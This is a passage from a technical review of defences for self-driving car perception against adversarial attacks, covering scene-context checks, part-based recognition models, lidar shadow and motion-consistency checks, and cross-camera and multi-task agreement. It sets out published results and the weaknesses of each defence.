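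In one of the paper's examples, the perturbation that disguised a car as a television also made part of a car park look like a table. In another, the perturbation that disguised a car as a bicycle also produced a person overlapping the supposed bicycle. The researchers had not specified these extra objects. The attack's search arrived at them because they made the context profiles more normal.

Keeping SCEME's parameters secret didn't help. In a grey-box test on VOC, the attacker knew the design of the detector and the check but not their parameters or training data, and computed the attack on a substitute system trained on similar photographs. Attempts to produce a wrong label still succeeded 81% of the time, about as often as with full access.

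Limiting where the attacker could make changes helped more. When the perturbation had to stay inside the target object's box, the success rate on VOC fell from 80% to 59% for attacks that change an object's label and from 66% to 33% for attacks that make an object appear. Some of this drop may be due to the smaller area available, but it suggests that a context check is more useful against an attacker who puts stickers on a sign than against one who can alter the whole digital image. The success rate of attacks that hide an object fell only from 86% to 79%, presumably because a missing object seldom makes the rest of the scene inconsistent.

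The attacks also succeeded less often when the picture contained more objects. Yin and colleagues suggest that this is because more objects are harder to keep consistent, as in the example with two and five changes. They conclude that modelling context robustly remains an open problem.

### Planning changes to several objects

The attack on SCEME relied on a copy of the check or a close substitute. *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (Cai, Rane and colleagues, 2022) studied an attacker who can't access the target system or observe its outputs and has only one attempt. The attacker still knows which objects tend to appear together, because anyone can count how often they do in a public dataset.

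The target system in this study uses a co-occurrence graph, which connects two labels if they have appeared in the same training picture. It accepts a list of objects only if every pair is connected. In the paper's example, a picture shows a person, a crosswalk and a stop sign. If the attacker changes only the crosswalk's label to "boat", the system rejects the list because "boat" and "stop sign" aren't connected. If the attacker also changes the stop sign's label to "water", the system accepts the list "person, boat, water".

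The attacker uses the same kind of graph to choose a set of wrong labels that fit the target label. The attacker also bases this choice on earlier tests on its own detector, which show which changes are likely to work. The attacker then computes one perturbation for the whole plan.

Cai and colleagues tested 500 pictures from each of VOC and COCO. Three of the four detectors differed in design from the one the attacker used to compute the perturbation. The table gives the percentage of attacks that produced the target label and passed the check, at an l_∞ limit of 10 steps. Ranges cover the three detectors with different designs.

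| Attack | VOC, known detector | VOC, unfamiliar detectors | COCO, known detector | COCO, unfamiliar detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels for the other objects | 30 | 14–18 | 40 | 12–16 |
| Change to the target object only | 48 | 14–20 | 47 | 10–18 |
| Planned changes | 71 | 23–28 | 58 | 16–25 |

The middle row is a better comparison for planned changes than the random changes the paper emphasises, because an attacker who knows nothing about context has no reason to relabel the other objects at random. Planning still helped, though less than the first row suggests. In the middle row, a single change was enough in almost half of the attempts on the known detector, so the check is also permissive.

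Most attacks on unfamiliar detectors failed at this limit. The reported rates don't separate attacks that failed to fool the detector from those that failed to pass the check, so it is unclear how much protection the check provided. With a limit of 50 steps, which can produce visible noise, planned changes succeeded on unfamiliar detectors in 51% to 62% of VOC pictures.

Repeated attempts also raised the attacker's success rate. At the limit of 10, an attacker who could see whether each attempt had worked, and then changed another object, reached 36% to 46% on the unfamiliar detectors after feedback from five earlier attempts. Restricting repeated submissions of similar images could therefore make such an attack harder.

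Cai and colleagues assumed that the attacker and defender had the same labels and the same statistics about which objects appear together. They note that this is rarely true in practice and that their graph ignores size, position and background. A defender with private data or a richer model of context might resist attacks better, but the results on SCEME, which uses all four kinds of context, are a reason for caution about expecting a richer model to help.

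### Real scenes that break the rules

In the example with 1,000 scenes, 2 contain a real boat, perhaps being towed on a trailer. The check flags every such scene, so if attacks are rarer than real boats, most of its alarms about boats will be false.

The problem grows with the number of classes. Suppose that 40 kinds of objects each appear in 0.5% of these scenes, independently of one another. About 18% of real scenes then contain at least one of them, and a 1% threshold flags all of those scenes.

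A better measure of association can remove some of these alarms. *ContextShift* (2026), a benchmark of how far object detectors depend on context, measures how well an object suits a background with normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(x, y) = log(p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y))) / (−log p(x, y)),

where p(x, y) is the probability that x and y occur together and p(x) and p(y) are their separate probabilities. The result is 0 if x and y are unrelated, 1 if they always occur together and −1 if they never do. Suppose fire hydrants appear in 0.5% of traffic scenes but in only 0.1% of all pictures. The 1% threshold flags them, although they are five times as common in traffic as elsewhere, so their NPMI is positive. If boats appear in 3% of all pictures and 0.2% of traffic scenes, their NPMI is negative. This measure spares the hydrant but still flags the boat on the trailer.

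*ContextShift* also observes that detectors themselves rely on patterns in an object's surroundings that don't determine what the object is. If the main model already relies on context, a context check is not independent of it. An unusual scene may cause the main model to mislabel an object and the check to reject a correct label.

An attack on one object can also make a defense flag another object that wasn't attacked. In one of SCEME's tests, the attacker changed the label of a horse, which altered the context of its rider enough for SCEME to flag the rider too. Li and colleagues report that this rarely happened, because the person's appearance and other context usually outweighed the change.

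False alarms on strange but real scenes are hard to measure because photograph collections contain few such scenes. *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (2025) addresses this shortage by using a generative model to replace objects in COCO pictures, producing 97,722 images with objects that do or don't suit their surroundings. It presents an out-of-place object as a clue that someone has manipulated the image, but an out-of-place object seen by a car's camera could equally be real, such as a zebra that has escaped from a zoo. Because all the replacement objects are artificial, comparing suitable and unsuitable ones can isolate the effect of context, but it can't show how often a system would raise false alarms on real roads.

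In their paper on SCENE-BERT, Yin and colleagues accept that the system can't detect a bus labelled as a car. They reply, reasonably, that context checks can complement methods that examine individual objects. They also argue that errors which suit the scene are likely to do less harm, since a vehicle that mistakes a bus for a car will still avoid it. That argument works for a bus but not for a hidden pedestrian, because the scene is also plausible without the pedestrian.

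Cai and colleagues suggest that defenders keep updating their training data and labels and develop richer models of context. New data would reduce false alarms, because it would eventually include boats on trailers. But if a system flags only pairs that are missing from its training data, each new pair also gives the attacker another combination that the system won't flag.

No detector published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have withstood either of the two context-aware attacks. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) checks for disagreement between the outputs of several tasks instead of between the objects in a scene. This check might catch a false bus that fits the street scene, if the attacker can't make the outputs of the other tasks consistent with it.

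## Recognising objects by their parts

Unlike a context check, which compares an object with its surroundings, a part-based defence examines the object itself, using facts about its parts, such as that a bird's head joins its torso. The idea comes from psychology. In 1987 Irving Biederman proposed that people recognise an object by dividing it into simple three-dimensional shapes, such as cylinders and cones, and comparing these shapes and their arrangement with objects they remember. A mug, for example, is a cylinder with a handle. Fewer than 40 shapes are enough, because even a few can be arranged to form a huge number of objects.

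*Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents a defence called ROCK, based on Biederman's theory that people recognise objects by their parts. A neural network first segments the picture, marking the area each part covers. A judgement step then chooses the category whose expected parts and connections best match the result. ROCK uses familiar parts such as heads, torsos and legs rather than Biederman's geometric shapes.

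### How ROCK scores an object

The segmentation network divides the picture into a 28-by-28 grid and gives each cell a probability for every part and for the background. Each category has its own parts, so "bird head" and "cat head" are separate labels. The network therefore has to distinguish birds from cats before any rule applies.

The judgement step then does the following for each category:

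1. It compares each cell's background probability with the total probability of the category's parts. If the parts have the higher total, it labels the cell with the most probable part.
2. It keeps the largest connected patch of each part and discards stray cells.
3. It checks which patches touch, and compares these links with a list that the researchers wrote for the category. The list for birds links the torso to the head and the legs.
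4. For each expected link r that is present, it adds up the network's confidence over all the cells of the two parts. This gives the link's strength, P_r.

The category's score is

S = Σ N_r m_r P_r / Σ N_r,

where m_r is 1 if the link is present and 0 if it is not, and N_r is the number of times the link occurs in the training set. Common links therefore count for more than links that are often hidden from view.

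Suppose a bird's head covers 40 cells, its torso 120 and its legs 20, all with confidence 0.8. The head–torso link has a strength of 160 × 0.8 = 128 and the torso–leg link 140 × 0.8 = 112. If the first link occurs 900 times in the training set and the second 300 times, the score for "bird" is 124. An attack that opens a narrow gap between the head and the torso removes the first link, and the score drops to about 28, although few cells have changed. Because the score drops abruptly when a link breaks, an attacker can't use its gradient to work out how to break one.

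ROCK's rules depend entirely on the segmentation produced by one network, whereas the road sign system's shape detectors are separate models. An attacker who controls ROCK's segmentation therefore controls all the evidence that its rules use.

### ROCK under attack

Training ROCK requires pictures in which people have outlined the objects' parts. Li and colleagues adapted three collections: 23,534 pictures of faces and bodies (two categories), Pascal-Part-C (8,609 pictures, 10 categories) and PartImageNet-C (20,509 pictures, 125 categories).

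The researchers designed five adaptive attacks. Four target only the segmentation, trying respectively to make it wrong in any way, turn it into background, scramble it cell by cell, and match the segmentation of another picture. The fifth targets the final score but skips the check for links, which has no gradient. It comes closest of the five to attacking the segmentation and the judgement together. The researchers also ran AutoAttack, using the gradients of whichever of the five was strongest.

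The table gives accuracy in percent under AutoAttack. The ordinary classifier has almost the same underlying network as ROCK. The l_∞ limits are in steps on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. "Enhanced" is a stronger adversarial training recipe than the basic one.

| Dataset | Adversarial training | Limit | Ordinary, clean | ROCK, clean | Ordinary, attacked | ROCK, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
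| Faces and bodies | None | 2 | 99.9 | 100 | 18.7 | 43.3 |
| Pascal-Part-C | None | 1 | 80.0 | 80.7 | 3.9 | 23.3 |
| Pascal-Part-C | None | 2 | 80.0 | 80.7 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| PartImageNet-C | None | 1 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 4.8 | 9.2 |
| Pascal-Part-C | Basic | 8 | 70.4 | 71.5 | 25.5 | 26.8 |
| PartImageNet-C | Basic | 8 | 50.9 | 51.6 | 10.4 | 11.8 |
| Pascal-Part-C | Enhanced | 8 | 72.4 | 73.4 | 25.1 | 31.7 |
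| PartImageNet-C | Enhanced | 8 | 53.5 | 54.5 | 9.7 | 17.3 |

ROCK did better in every row, but without adversarial training it failed on most Pascal-Part-C pictures at a limit of 1, which is far too small to see. With basic adversarial training, it led by little more than one point. The enhanced recipe widened the lead to about 7 points, though a larger ordinary network came within about 3 points of ROCK.

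ROCK also relies more on shape than ordinary classifiers do, as the theory suggests. When the researchers gave pictures of people the texture of dogs and limited the labels to "person" and "dog", an ordinary classifier classified 23% of the pictures as "person", while ROCK classified 46% that way.

### Part models trained end to end

In *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2022) also segment parts first, but they replace the written rules with a tiny neural network that learns to name the object from the segmentation. In one version, this network receives five numbers for each part: a confidence score, two coordinates for its centre and two measures of its spread. The network never receives the picture, so an attack can change its answer only by changing the segmentation.

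Every step has a gradient, so the researchers can train both networks together on a weighted sum of the errors in the object's label and in the parts. An attacker can also use these gradients to compute an attack on the whole system directly.

The researchers compared this version with a ResNet-50 classifier of similar size on three tasks: 11 broad groups such as "quadruped" (Part-ImageNet), people versus vehicles (Cityscapes), and five common kinds of object (PASCAL-Part). They used standard adversarial training and TRADES, a variant with an adjustable balance between clean accuracy and robustness. The table gives accuracy in percent, with AutoAttack at an l_∞ limit of 8.

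| Training | Dataset | ResNet-50, clean | Part model, clean | ResNet-50, attacked | Part model, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Part-ImageNet | 74.7 | 86.5 | 37.7 | 39.2 |
| Standard | Cityscapes | 79.5 | 94.2 | 68.4 | 69.9 |
| Standard | PASCAL-Part | 47.1 | 52.2 | 37.8 | 38.5 |
| TRADES | Part-ImageNet | 90.6 | 90.8 | 7.7 | 24.1 |
| TRADES | Cityscapes | 96.7 | 97.1 | 52.5 | 63.0 |
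| TRADES | PASCAL-Part | 80.2 | 88.5 | 12.6 | 29.5 |

With standard adversarial training, using parts mainly improved clean accuracy and added at most 1.5 points to accuracy under attack. The TRADES rows come from settings that keep clean accuracy high, where ResNet-50 loses much of its robustness and the part model loses less. Parts thus do more to reduce the clean accuracy lost in making a model robust than to raise the highest robustness it can reach.

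Without adversarial training, the part models had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack at this limit, so segmenting parts does not by itself defend against an attack of this size.

### Knowledge, extra labels or obscured gradients

A part-based model may outperform an ordinary classifier because the knowledge about parts is useful, the outlines give it more information to learn from, or its gradients are harder for an attacker to follow. Li and colleagues removed ROCK's components one by one, which helps separate these causes. The table shows accuracy in percent without adversarial training, under 40 steps of projected gradient descent.

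| Version | Pascal-Part-C, limit 1 | PartImageNet-C, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 5.4 | 23.1 |
| Segments whole objects | 14.4 | 24.9 |
| Segments parts, no rules | 19.4 | 27.9 |
| Parts and rules, equal weights | 27.5 | 30.9 |
| Full ROCK | 28.2 | 31.3 |

More than half of the gain on both datasets appeared before the researchers added any rules. The rules then added 8.1 and 3.0 points, but they also introduced the step without a gradient. These points may therefore reflect useful knowledge, a weaker attack or both.

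Another experiment suggests that the knowledge doesn't have to come from people. The researchers used an unsupervised method to divide objects into regions with no particular meaning, and replaced the written rules with links that appeared in at least 90% of a category's pictures. They kept the 45 categories whose regions looked reasonable. At a limit of 1, this version had 19.6% accuracy, against 22.6% for ROCK with real parts and 7.3% for the ordinary classifier. It kept about four-fifths of the gain without human part labels or commonsense rules. Clean accuracy fell from 69.1% to 61.0%.

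The end-to-end models provide cleaner evidence about the labels, because obscured gradients are unlikely to explain their results. Gradient-based attacks did far more damage than RayS, which uses only the system's answers and left accuracy at 71%. When Sitawarin and colleagues trained the same architecture on Part-ImageNet without part labels, accuracy under attack stayed at about 40%, but clean accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Outlines of whole objects recovered most of that loss in a second version of the model, which summarises each part's area on a coarse grid. Its clean accuracy was 76.9% with no outlines, up to 83.5% with object outlines and 85.6% with part outlines.

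The arrangement of the parts seems to have contributed nothing in this second version. Shrinking its grid from 4 by 4 to a single cell removes all information about where the parts are, yet accuracy stayed at 83.9% on clean pictures and 39.9% under attack. The part labels already indicate the kind of object, so the final network can identify the object from how much of each part is present.

Obscured gradients remain a serious possibility for ROCK. Four of the five attacks used to test it targeted only the segmentation, and such attacks can be much weaker than attacks on the final answer. When Sitawarin and colleagues attacked only the segmentation of a part model without adversarial training, its accuracy was still 34.9%, but attacking the whole model reduced it to 0%. Adding the segmentation error to the attacker's objective also weakened their attacks on adversarially trained models. The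 most effective attacks targeted only the final label.

ROCK's results under SPSA, which estimates gradients by querying the system with slightly different inputs, also raise doubts. On Pascal-Part-C, raising the limit from 4 to 8 lowered ROCK's accuracy only from 60.5% to 52.3%, while an ordinary classifier's fell from 33.5% to 10.7%. The gradient attacks had already cut ROCK's accuracy to 8.6% at a limit of 2, so SPSA must have missed many successful perturbations. The gradient attacks may also have missed some, because none of them replaced the check for links with a smooth approximation, the technique that broke several earlier defences whose gradients were obscured.

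### A test with a thousand categories

Two of ROCK's designers later acknowledged in *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) that ROCK's step without a gradient could have led them to overestimate its robustness. The paper adds part labels to ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of about 1.3 million training pictures in 1,000 categories. People outlined the parts in 100 pictures per category, and a network trained on these outlines labelled the rest.

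The new model, MPM, is an ordinary classifier with small side branches that learn to predict the parts during training. The branches are removed afterwards, so the finished system has no rules or obscured gradients, and any gain must come from training on the part labels.

That gain was small under AutoAttack at an l_∞ limit of 4, where MPM had 39.1% accuracy and the same classifier trained without parts had 38.1%. With 10,000 test pictures, each figure has a sampling error of about one point, although testing both models on the same pictures would make the difference more certain. Against l_2 attacks, which neither model had trained on, the gain was larger, from 21.6% to 24.3%. A two-stage model like that of Sitawarin and colleagues reached 38.7% at the l_∞ limit of 4, with more than twice as many parameters as MPM.

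### Annotation and objects without clear parts

Outlining parts is slow. Fifty annotators spent about 8,000 hours on *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, or roughly five minutes for each of the 91,000 newly labelled pictures. Labels that are faster to make can replace many of these outlines. Sitawarin and colleagues kept a tenth of their Part-ImageNet outlines and used a network to predict the others, which lowered clean accuracy by less than one point and did not lower accuracy under attack. Boxes around the parts worked almost as well as outlines on two of the three datasets, but on PASCAL-Part they lowered clean accuracy by 11 points.

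Some objects have no obvious parts to outline. The annotators treated a flatworm as a single part, and ROCK's designers suggest treating the curved lines on a basketball as its parts. ROCK also needs at least two visible parts to find a link between them, so a close-up of a cat's face could leave it with no evidence for the right answer. In the new dataset, 46% of the pictures have only one or two labelled parts.

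### Changing all the parts together

The most direct way around ROCK's rules is to change the parts consistently. If an attacker turns a bird's head and torso into a cat's, the two still touch, and the link that supported "bird" now supports "cat". The rules are even less useful for telling one four-legged animal from another, because most have the same parts in the same arrangement.

ROCK's designers tested a version of this attack that aimed for the segmentation of another picture. At a limit of 1 on Pascal-Part-C, accuracy under this attack was 36.5%, making it the weakest of the five, so at that limit disrupting the segmentation was easier than forging one. At a limit of 2, accuracy fell to 8.8%, almost the same as under the strongest attack. But matching another picture's segmentation also requires changing the object's shape. Keeping the shape and changing only the labels might require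 a smaller perturbation.

Attacks on the end-to-end models used this strategy even though they were not designed to. Sitawarin and colleagues observed that successful attacks usually left the shapes of the parts intact and changed only the parts' category. Such a result would satisfy ROCK's rules, because every link would still be in place.

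## Checking predictions against motion, geometry and other sensors

Checks on parts and on scenes rely on a single image, so an attacker who controls that image can manipulate all the evidence. A self-driving car has more to compare because it records many frames per second and usually has several cameras, a speedometer and often a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Objects don't jump between frames, solid things block what is behind them, and two views of the same street must agree. Several defences test a system's output against these facts.

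### Faking an object in a laser scan

A lidar measures how long each pulse takes to return and uses these times to build a point cloud, a set of points on the surfaces around the car. A detector then draws boxes around the vehicles and people in the cloud. An attacker at the roadside can receive the pulses and send back false ones, delayed so that each false point appears at the desired distance.

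*Shadow-Catcher* (Hau, Demetriou and colleagues, 2020) describes how this attack improved. The first attackers couldn't place false points closer than 20 metres. Later ones placed 10 points near the car, then 100, then 200 within a horizontal angle of 10 degrees. Two hundred points can make a detector report a nonexistent car a few metres ahead, and the real car may then brake hard.

### Objects without a history

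Suppose a stationary car's detector reports a vehicle ahead, and a tenth of a second later reports it 4 metres farther away. The vehicle would have to be travelling at 40 metres per second (144 km/h), which is too fast for a city street, so a speed check flags it. If an attacker moves a fake vehicle only 1.5 metres in the same time, its implied speed is 15 metres per second (54 km/h), and it passes the check.

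The check also depends on measurements that may be wrong. If the observing car is driving forwards at 10 metres per second, the second vehicle's speed is 25 metres per second, not 15. An error of half a metre in one position changes the calculated speed by 5 metres per second, so the speed limit in the check has to leave room for error.

You, Hau and Demetriou (2021), in *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, built a related check called 3D-TC2, which compares expected and detected positions instead of computing speeds:

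1. A detector draws boxes around the objects in the current scan.
2. A separate network, MotionNet, uses the previous 20 scans to predict the current scene as a map seen from above. It labels each cell of the map as vehicle, bike, pedestrian, other or background.
3. The system projects the boxes onto the map.
4. If the most common label inside a box differs from the detector's label, the system raises an alarm.

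A fake car that appears in a single scan is missing from the earlier ones, so MotionNet predicts background where the detector reports a car. The researchers added a fake object 5 to 8 metres ahead in 362 scans from ten drives in the nuScenes dataset. The table shows what share of the fakes that fooled each of two lidar detectors were flagged.

| Fake object | PointPillars | SECOND |
|---|---|---|
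| Car | 98.6% | 98.3% |
| Pedestrian | 56.9% | 47.5% |
| Cyclist | 95.0% | 45.8% |

The 95% figure for cyclists probably means little, because MotionNet gave the right label to fewer than 3% of the cells inside the boxes of real cyclists near the car, so the check would flag most real cyclists too. The paper doesn't report a separate false alarm rate, but it gives a "recall" of about 92% for cars, which it describes as covering both fake and genuine objects. Processing a scan took 24 milliseconds, including about 5 for the comparison.

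You et al. assume an attacker who knows the whole system, but the fake objects they tested were not designed to evade the check and lasted only one scan. They leave attacks on successive scans to future work, although they cite research in which attackers tracked a moving car while spoofing its lidar. An attacker who kept a fake car in view for 20 scans, about one second in this dataset, could give it the missing history. The attacker would still risk detection during the first few scans, unless the fake car started far away, where new objects often come into view.

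### Objects without a proper shadow

Shadow-Catcher needs only one scan. A solid object blocks the laser pulses, so the region behind it should contain no points. In 120 street scenes from the KITTI dataset, Hau and colleagues found such a shadow behind 597 of 607 objects. The exceptions were objects such as a person standing directly in front of a vehicle.

A fake object also has a partial shadow, because the lidar keeps only the strongest return from each pulse and each false point therefore replaces a real one farther away. But the lidar in these recordings places an average of 859 points on a bare 2-by-2-metre patch of ground 5 to 10 metres away. With 200 false points, an attacker can't remove enough of the ground points behind a nearby fake to complete its shadow.

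For each detected object, Shadow-Catcher draws lines from the lidar past the edges of the box to find the shadow's sides. It computes the shadow's length from similar triangles:

l = d × h / (H − h),

where d is the distance to the far side of the object, h the object's height and H the lidar's height. If the lidar is 2 metres high and the object is 1.5 metres high and 10 metres away, the shadow is 30 metres long.

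The system then looks for points in this region, up to 0.2 metres above the ground. Real shadows contain a few stray points, mostly near the edges, so the system gives more weight to points close to the object and along the shadow's centre line. If the average weight exceeds a threshold, the system raises an alarm. A small classifier then examines how the points cluster to decide whether the object is fake or someone has put false points into a real object's shadow. Without this check, an attacker could exploit the defence to make the system dismiss a real pedestrian as fake.

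The test used 600 scenes, each with a fake car, pedestrian or cyclist 5 to 8 metres ahead. Shadow-Catcher detected 94% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 6.9% of the real objects, taking 3 to 21 milliseconds per object. If a scene had five real objects and errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the first step would be about 30%, though the classifier can correct some of these. Most false alarms arose because a larger object stood behind the first one and left points in its estimated shadow, which doesn't exactly match the region the first object blocks. The researchers chose the threshold on the same scenes they used for testing.

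### Attackers who plan for the shadow check

Hau and colleagues tested the classifier against an attacker who knows how it works and adds false points to a real object's shadow. They started with an empty shadow and calculated which patterns the attacker could create with a given number of points. By the classifier's measures, 86% of real shadows were empty. With up to 200 points, no pattern made the classifier call the object a fake. At the time, 200 was also the most points attackers had managed to add, so the result leaves little margin for stronger attacks.

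The researchers ran no equivalent test for fake objects. They made these by thinning real objects to 200 points, without choosing the points to get past the check. Because the score is an average over the points that remain in the shadow, an attacker might lower it by clearing the most heavily weighted area first, even if many other points remained. The false points would also have to look like a car to the detector, so it is unclear how well this would work.

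The attack gets easier with distance. At 15 to 20 metres, the same patch of ground has only 196 points, and 200 false points can produce a convincing shadow. Hau and colleagues therefore put the check's effective range at 10 metres. They add that no defence would work if the attacker could match the lidar's point density.

An earlier defence, CARLO, has a similar limit. It was introduced in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) and detects fake vehicles by checking whether they block laser pulses as real ones do. The paper warned that CARLO might stop working as spoofing equipment improved. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) found a weakness that attackers could exploit without better equipment. Simple fakes placed beyond the zone just ahead of the car succeeded about as often with CARLO as without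 it. A fake vehicle that started far away and approached could evade the defence for many frames.

The same approach would give a fake vehicle the history that 3D-TC2 checks for. Shadow-Catcher might still detect it within 10 metres, but by then the real car could already have braked.

Shadows can also reveal objects that an attacker has hidden from the detector, which context checks are bad at finding. Hau and Demetriou (2022), in *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, search the scan for empty regions and then locate whatever causes them. A pedestrian whom the detector misses still blocks the laser and so casts a shadow. 3D-TC2 cannot detect an object that is hidden from the moment it comes into range, because nothing changes abruptly.

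### Objects that move like something else

An attacker can also make a detector give a real object the wrong label. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) considers a screen on the back of a truck that makes the following car's detector label the truck a person. The paper's defence, PercepGuard, gives an auxiliary model only the position, height and width of the object's bounding box in each frame. The model learns from driving videos how the boxes of each class usually change. If it infers "car" from the movement while the detector reports "person", PercepGuard raises an alarm.

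On BDD100K, a collection of American driving videos, the false alarm rate was 5%. The model needed about five frames, which the researchers say is 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second. But their videos had five frames per second, so five frames covered almost a second of movement. It is unclear whether the model would be as accurate with five frames recorded in a sixth of that time.

Man and colleagues ran the kind of joint search that the KEMLP evaluation lacked. Their adaptive attacker knows the parameters of both the detector and PercepGuard and minimises

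size of the change + 100 × detector loss + 100 × movement loss.

The detector loss falls as the detector becomes more confident in the wrong label, and the movement loss falls as the boxes become more typical of that label. The table gives results for attacks that try to make the detector label a car as a person, in images of 416 by 416 pixels. An attack succeeds only if it fools the detector and raises no alarm.

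| Patch size in pixels | Detected, check ignored | Detected, check included | Successful attacks, check included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 99.6% | 98.7% | 0.9% |
| 40 × 40 | 100% | 90.3% | 7.8% |
| 60 × 60 | 100% | 85.7% | 12.6% |

The largest patch could cover the whole back of most cars in the videos. When the attacker could alter everything except the sky, detection fell to 42%. The paper's formula gives a success rate of about 51% for these attacks, but its table gives 63%.

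The adaptive attack exploits an ambiguity in how boxes move. When one car follows another at the same speed, the leading car's box hardly moves in the picture. A pedestrian's box may also hardly move when the observing car is waiting at a crossing. The attacker therefore only has to make the car's box tall and narrow. PercepGuard can tell the two cases apart if it also receives the observing car's speed, because no pedestrian keeps pace with a car at 40 miles per hour.

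This version also received the other object's relative velocity, measured by lidar. The researchers tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator, using 60-pixel patches. Its false alarm rate was about 8%.

| Sensors under the attacker's control | Detected | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Camera and lidar | 97.9% | 1.9% |
| Camera and speed sensor | 85.3% | 13.3% |
| All three | 72.7% | 24.8% |

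The car's own speed matters most because changes in a box's size already indicate much about relative velocity. One known way to falsify the speed sensor's readings requires a device within a few centimetres of the vehicle. But an attacker who controls all three sensors can use the additional measurements to deceive the system in more ways.

### The price of a consistent attack

For their road tests, Man and colleagues mounted a 40-inch screen on a pickup truck and also projected images onto the truck from the car behind. They report that PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. Both misses involved photographs of people shown while the vehicles were moving at 2 miles per hour, a normal speed for a pedestrian. PercepGuard also caught every adaptive patch that fooled the detector, but these patches were 20 by 20 pixels, a size at which almost no adaptive attack had succeeded in the digital test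 either.

The researchers estimate that a 60-pixel patch, seen from 5 metres, would need a 120-inch outdoor screen costing about $40,000. A projector bright enough to use at night would cost about $13,000, and one bright enough for daylight about $375,000. The attack needs a display because it computes a new pattern for every frame. A printed pattern would be far cheaper, but the same print would have to fool both models in every frame, and the researchers did not test one.

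*VOGUES* describes a later system that reconstructs the parts of a tracked object and uses an auxiliary model to check that they behave consistently over time. The system detected 96.8% of attacks, with a false alarm rate of 3.3%. Adaptive attacks needed perturbations 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on object tracking.

None of these movement checks would help with the stickers on the stop sign, because stop signs and speed limit signs both stand still, so the false label "Speed Limit 45" fits the sign's movement. Video can still help through the method in *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* (Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues, 2023), which changes the brightness of each frame, tests whether the classifier's output changes sharply, and takes a majority vote over recent frames. The vote averages out occasional errors, but the method uses no facts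 about signs. The stickers are present in every frame, so if they evade the test in one frame, they may evade it in most.

### Agreement between cameras and over time

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) looks for inconsistencies between images from three cameras with overlapping views and between images from two successive moments. A network converts each of the six images into 64 numbers. One module compares the cameras, a second compares the two moments, and a final layer outputs "benign" or the name of one of three attacks. The attacks are blur from sound waves that disturb the camera's stabiliser, coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference, and a bounded perturbation that makes false objects appear.

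The researchers trained the system on one simulated route in CARLA and tested it on another, with 4,450 examples. It detected every attack and raised no false alarms, taking 0.16 milliseconds per example.

These perfect scores are weaker evidence for consistency checking than they seem. The system was tested on the same three attacks it trained on, so the results don't show whether it would recognise a fourth. In some cases, the earlier pictures are attacked and the current ones are clean, so the correct answer is "benign" despite the sudden change. In others, both sets are attacked, and the correct answer is the attack's name even if they look alike. Disagreement over time therefore can't determine the answer, and the network must be using other evidence from the current pictures. That evidence could be either disagreement between the cameras or the look of blur or stripes. CyberDet, an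 existing detector that the researchers adapted for comparison, reached 98.1% accuracy.

Sahu and colleagues did not test an adaptive attacker. They argue that such an attacker would need very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, and that background noise makes such precision difficult. This is plausible for the sound and electromagnetic attacks but doesn't apply to the digital attack, where the attacker sets pixel values directly.

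### Agreement between two tasks

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* runs two models on a single picture. An object detector draws boxes around objects, and a segmentation model marks their outlines. Two findings match if they have the same label and overlap by at least a set amount, such as 50%. The consistency score is the harmonic mean of two shares, which are the matching fractions of each model's findings. If the detector reports ten objects, the segmentation model reports eight and six match, the shares are 0.6 and 0.75, and the score is 0.67. A low score triggers an alarm.

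The researchers attacked 1,000 images from BDD100K using projected gradient descent with an l_∞ limit of 16 steps, targeting one model at a time. They tested 30 pairs of models. The ROC-AUC was above 0.85 for every pair and 0.999 for the best pair, which processed 20 images per second. The paper doesn't choose a single threshold and report its false alarm rate.

Surprisingly, the best pairs of models had similar designs. A perturbation aimed at one model often fooled the other too, but it made them detect different false objects, so their outputs disagreed more than when only one model failed. Transfer between models can therefore help this check detect an attack.

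The paper also tests two attacks on a pair of models together. Clean pictures had an average consistency score of 0.91 for this pair. An attack designed only to make both models fail lowered the score to 0.34. An adaptive attack that also rewarded agreement between the models lowered it only to 0.52 and still removed almost all of their accuracy. With the greatest weight on agreement, the ROC-AUC was still 0.95. But the adaptive attack measured agreement between the models' preliminary proposals, not their final matched objects, and the researchers acknowledge that a better loss function might do more damage.

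These attacks also tried to spoil as much of the picture as possible, which makes them easy to notice. If both models correctly find the same ten objects and an attacker then hides one of them, a pedestrian, from both models, the remaining nine still match and the score is a perfect 1. If the attacker hides the pedestrian only from the detector, the score is still 0.95, above the average for clean pictures. A score for the whole picture is therefore a poor way to detect an attack on one object.

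### Physical laws and usual patterns

Real scenes sometimes break the usual patterns. A stop sign on the back of a road crew's truck moves at the speed of traffic, so PercepGuard would probably flag it as an attack. A boat on a trailer breaks the pattern of which objects appear together, but it still blocks a laser like any other solid object. Checks based on physical laws should therefore raise fewer false alarms on strange but real scenes than checks based on usual patterns, provided the system estimates the shadow or path correctly.

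Physical laws aren't necessarily harder to evade than usual patterns, and the published tests don't show that they are. PercepGuard relies on a usual pattern, yet it detected 99.4% of adaptive attacks when the attacker controlled only the camera. Shadow-Catcher relies on a physical law, but its range is only 10 metres, and it hasn't been tested against fake objects designed to defeat it. The two systems were tested on different data and against different attackers, so their results can't be used to rank the two kinds of knowledge.

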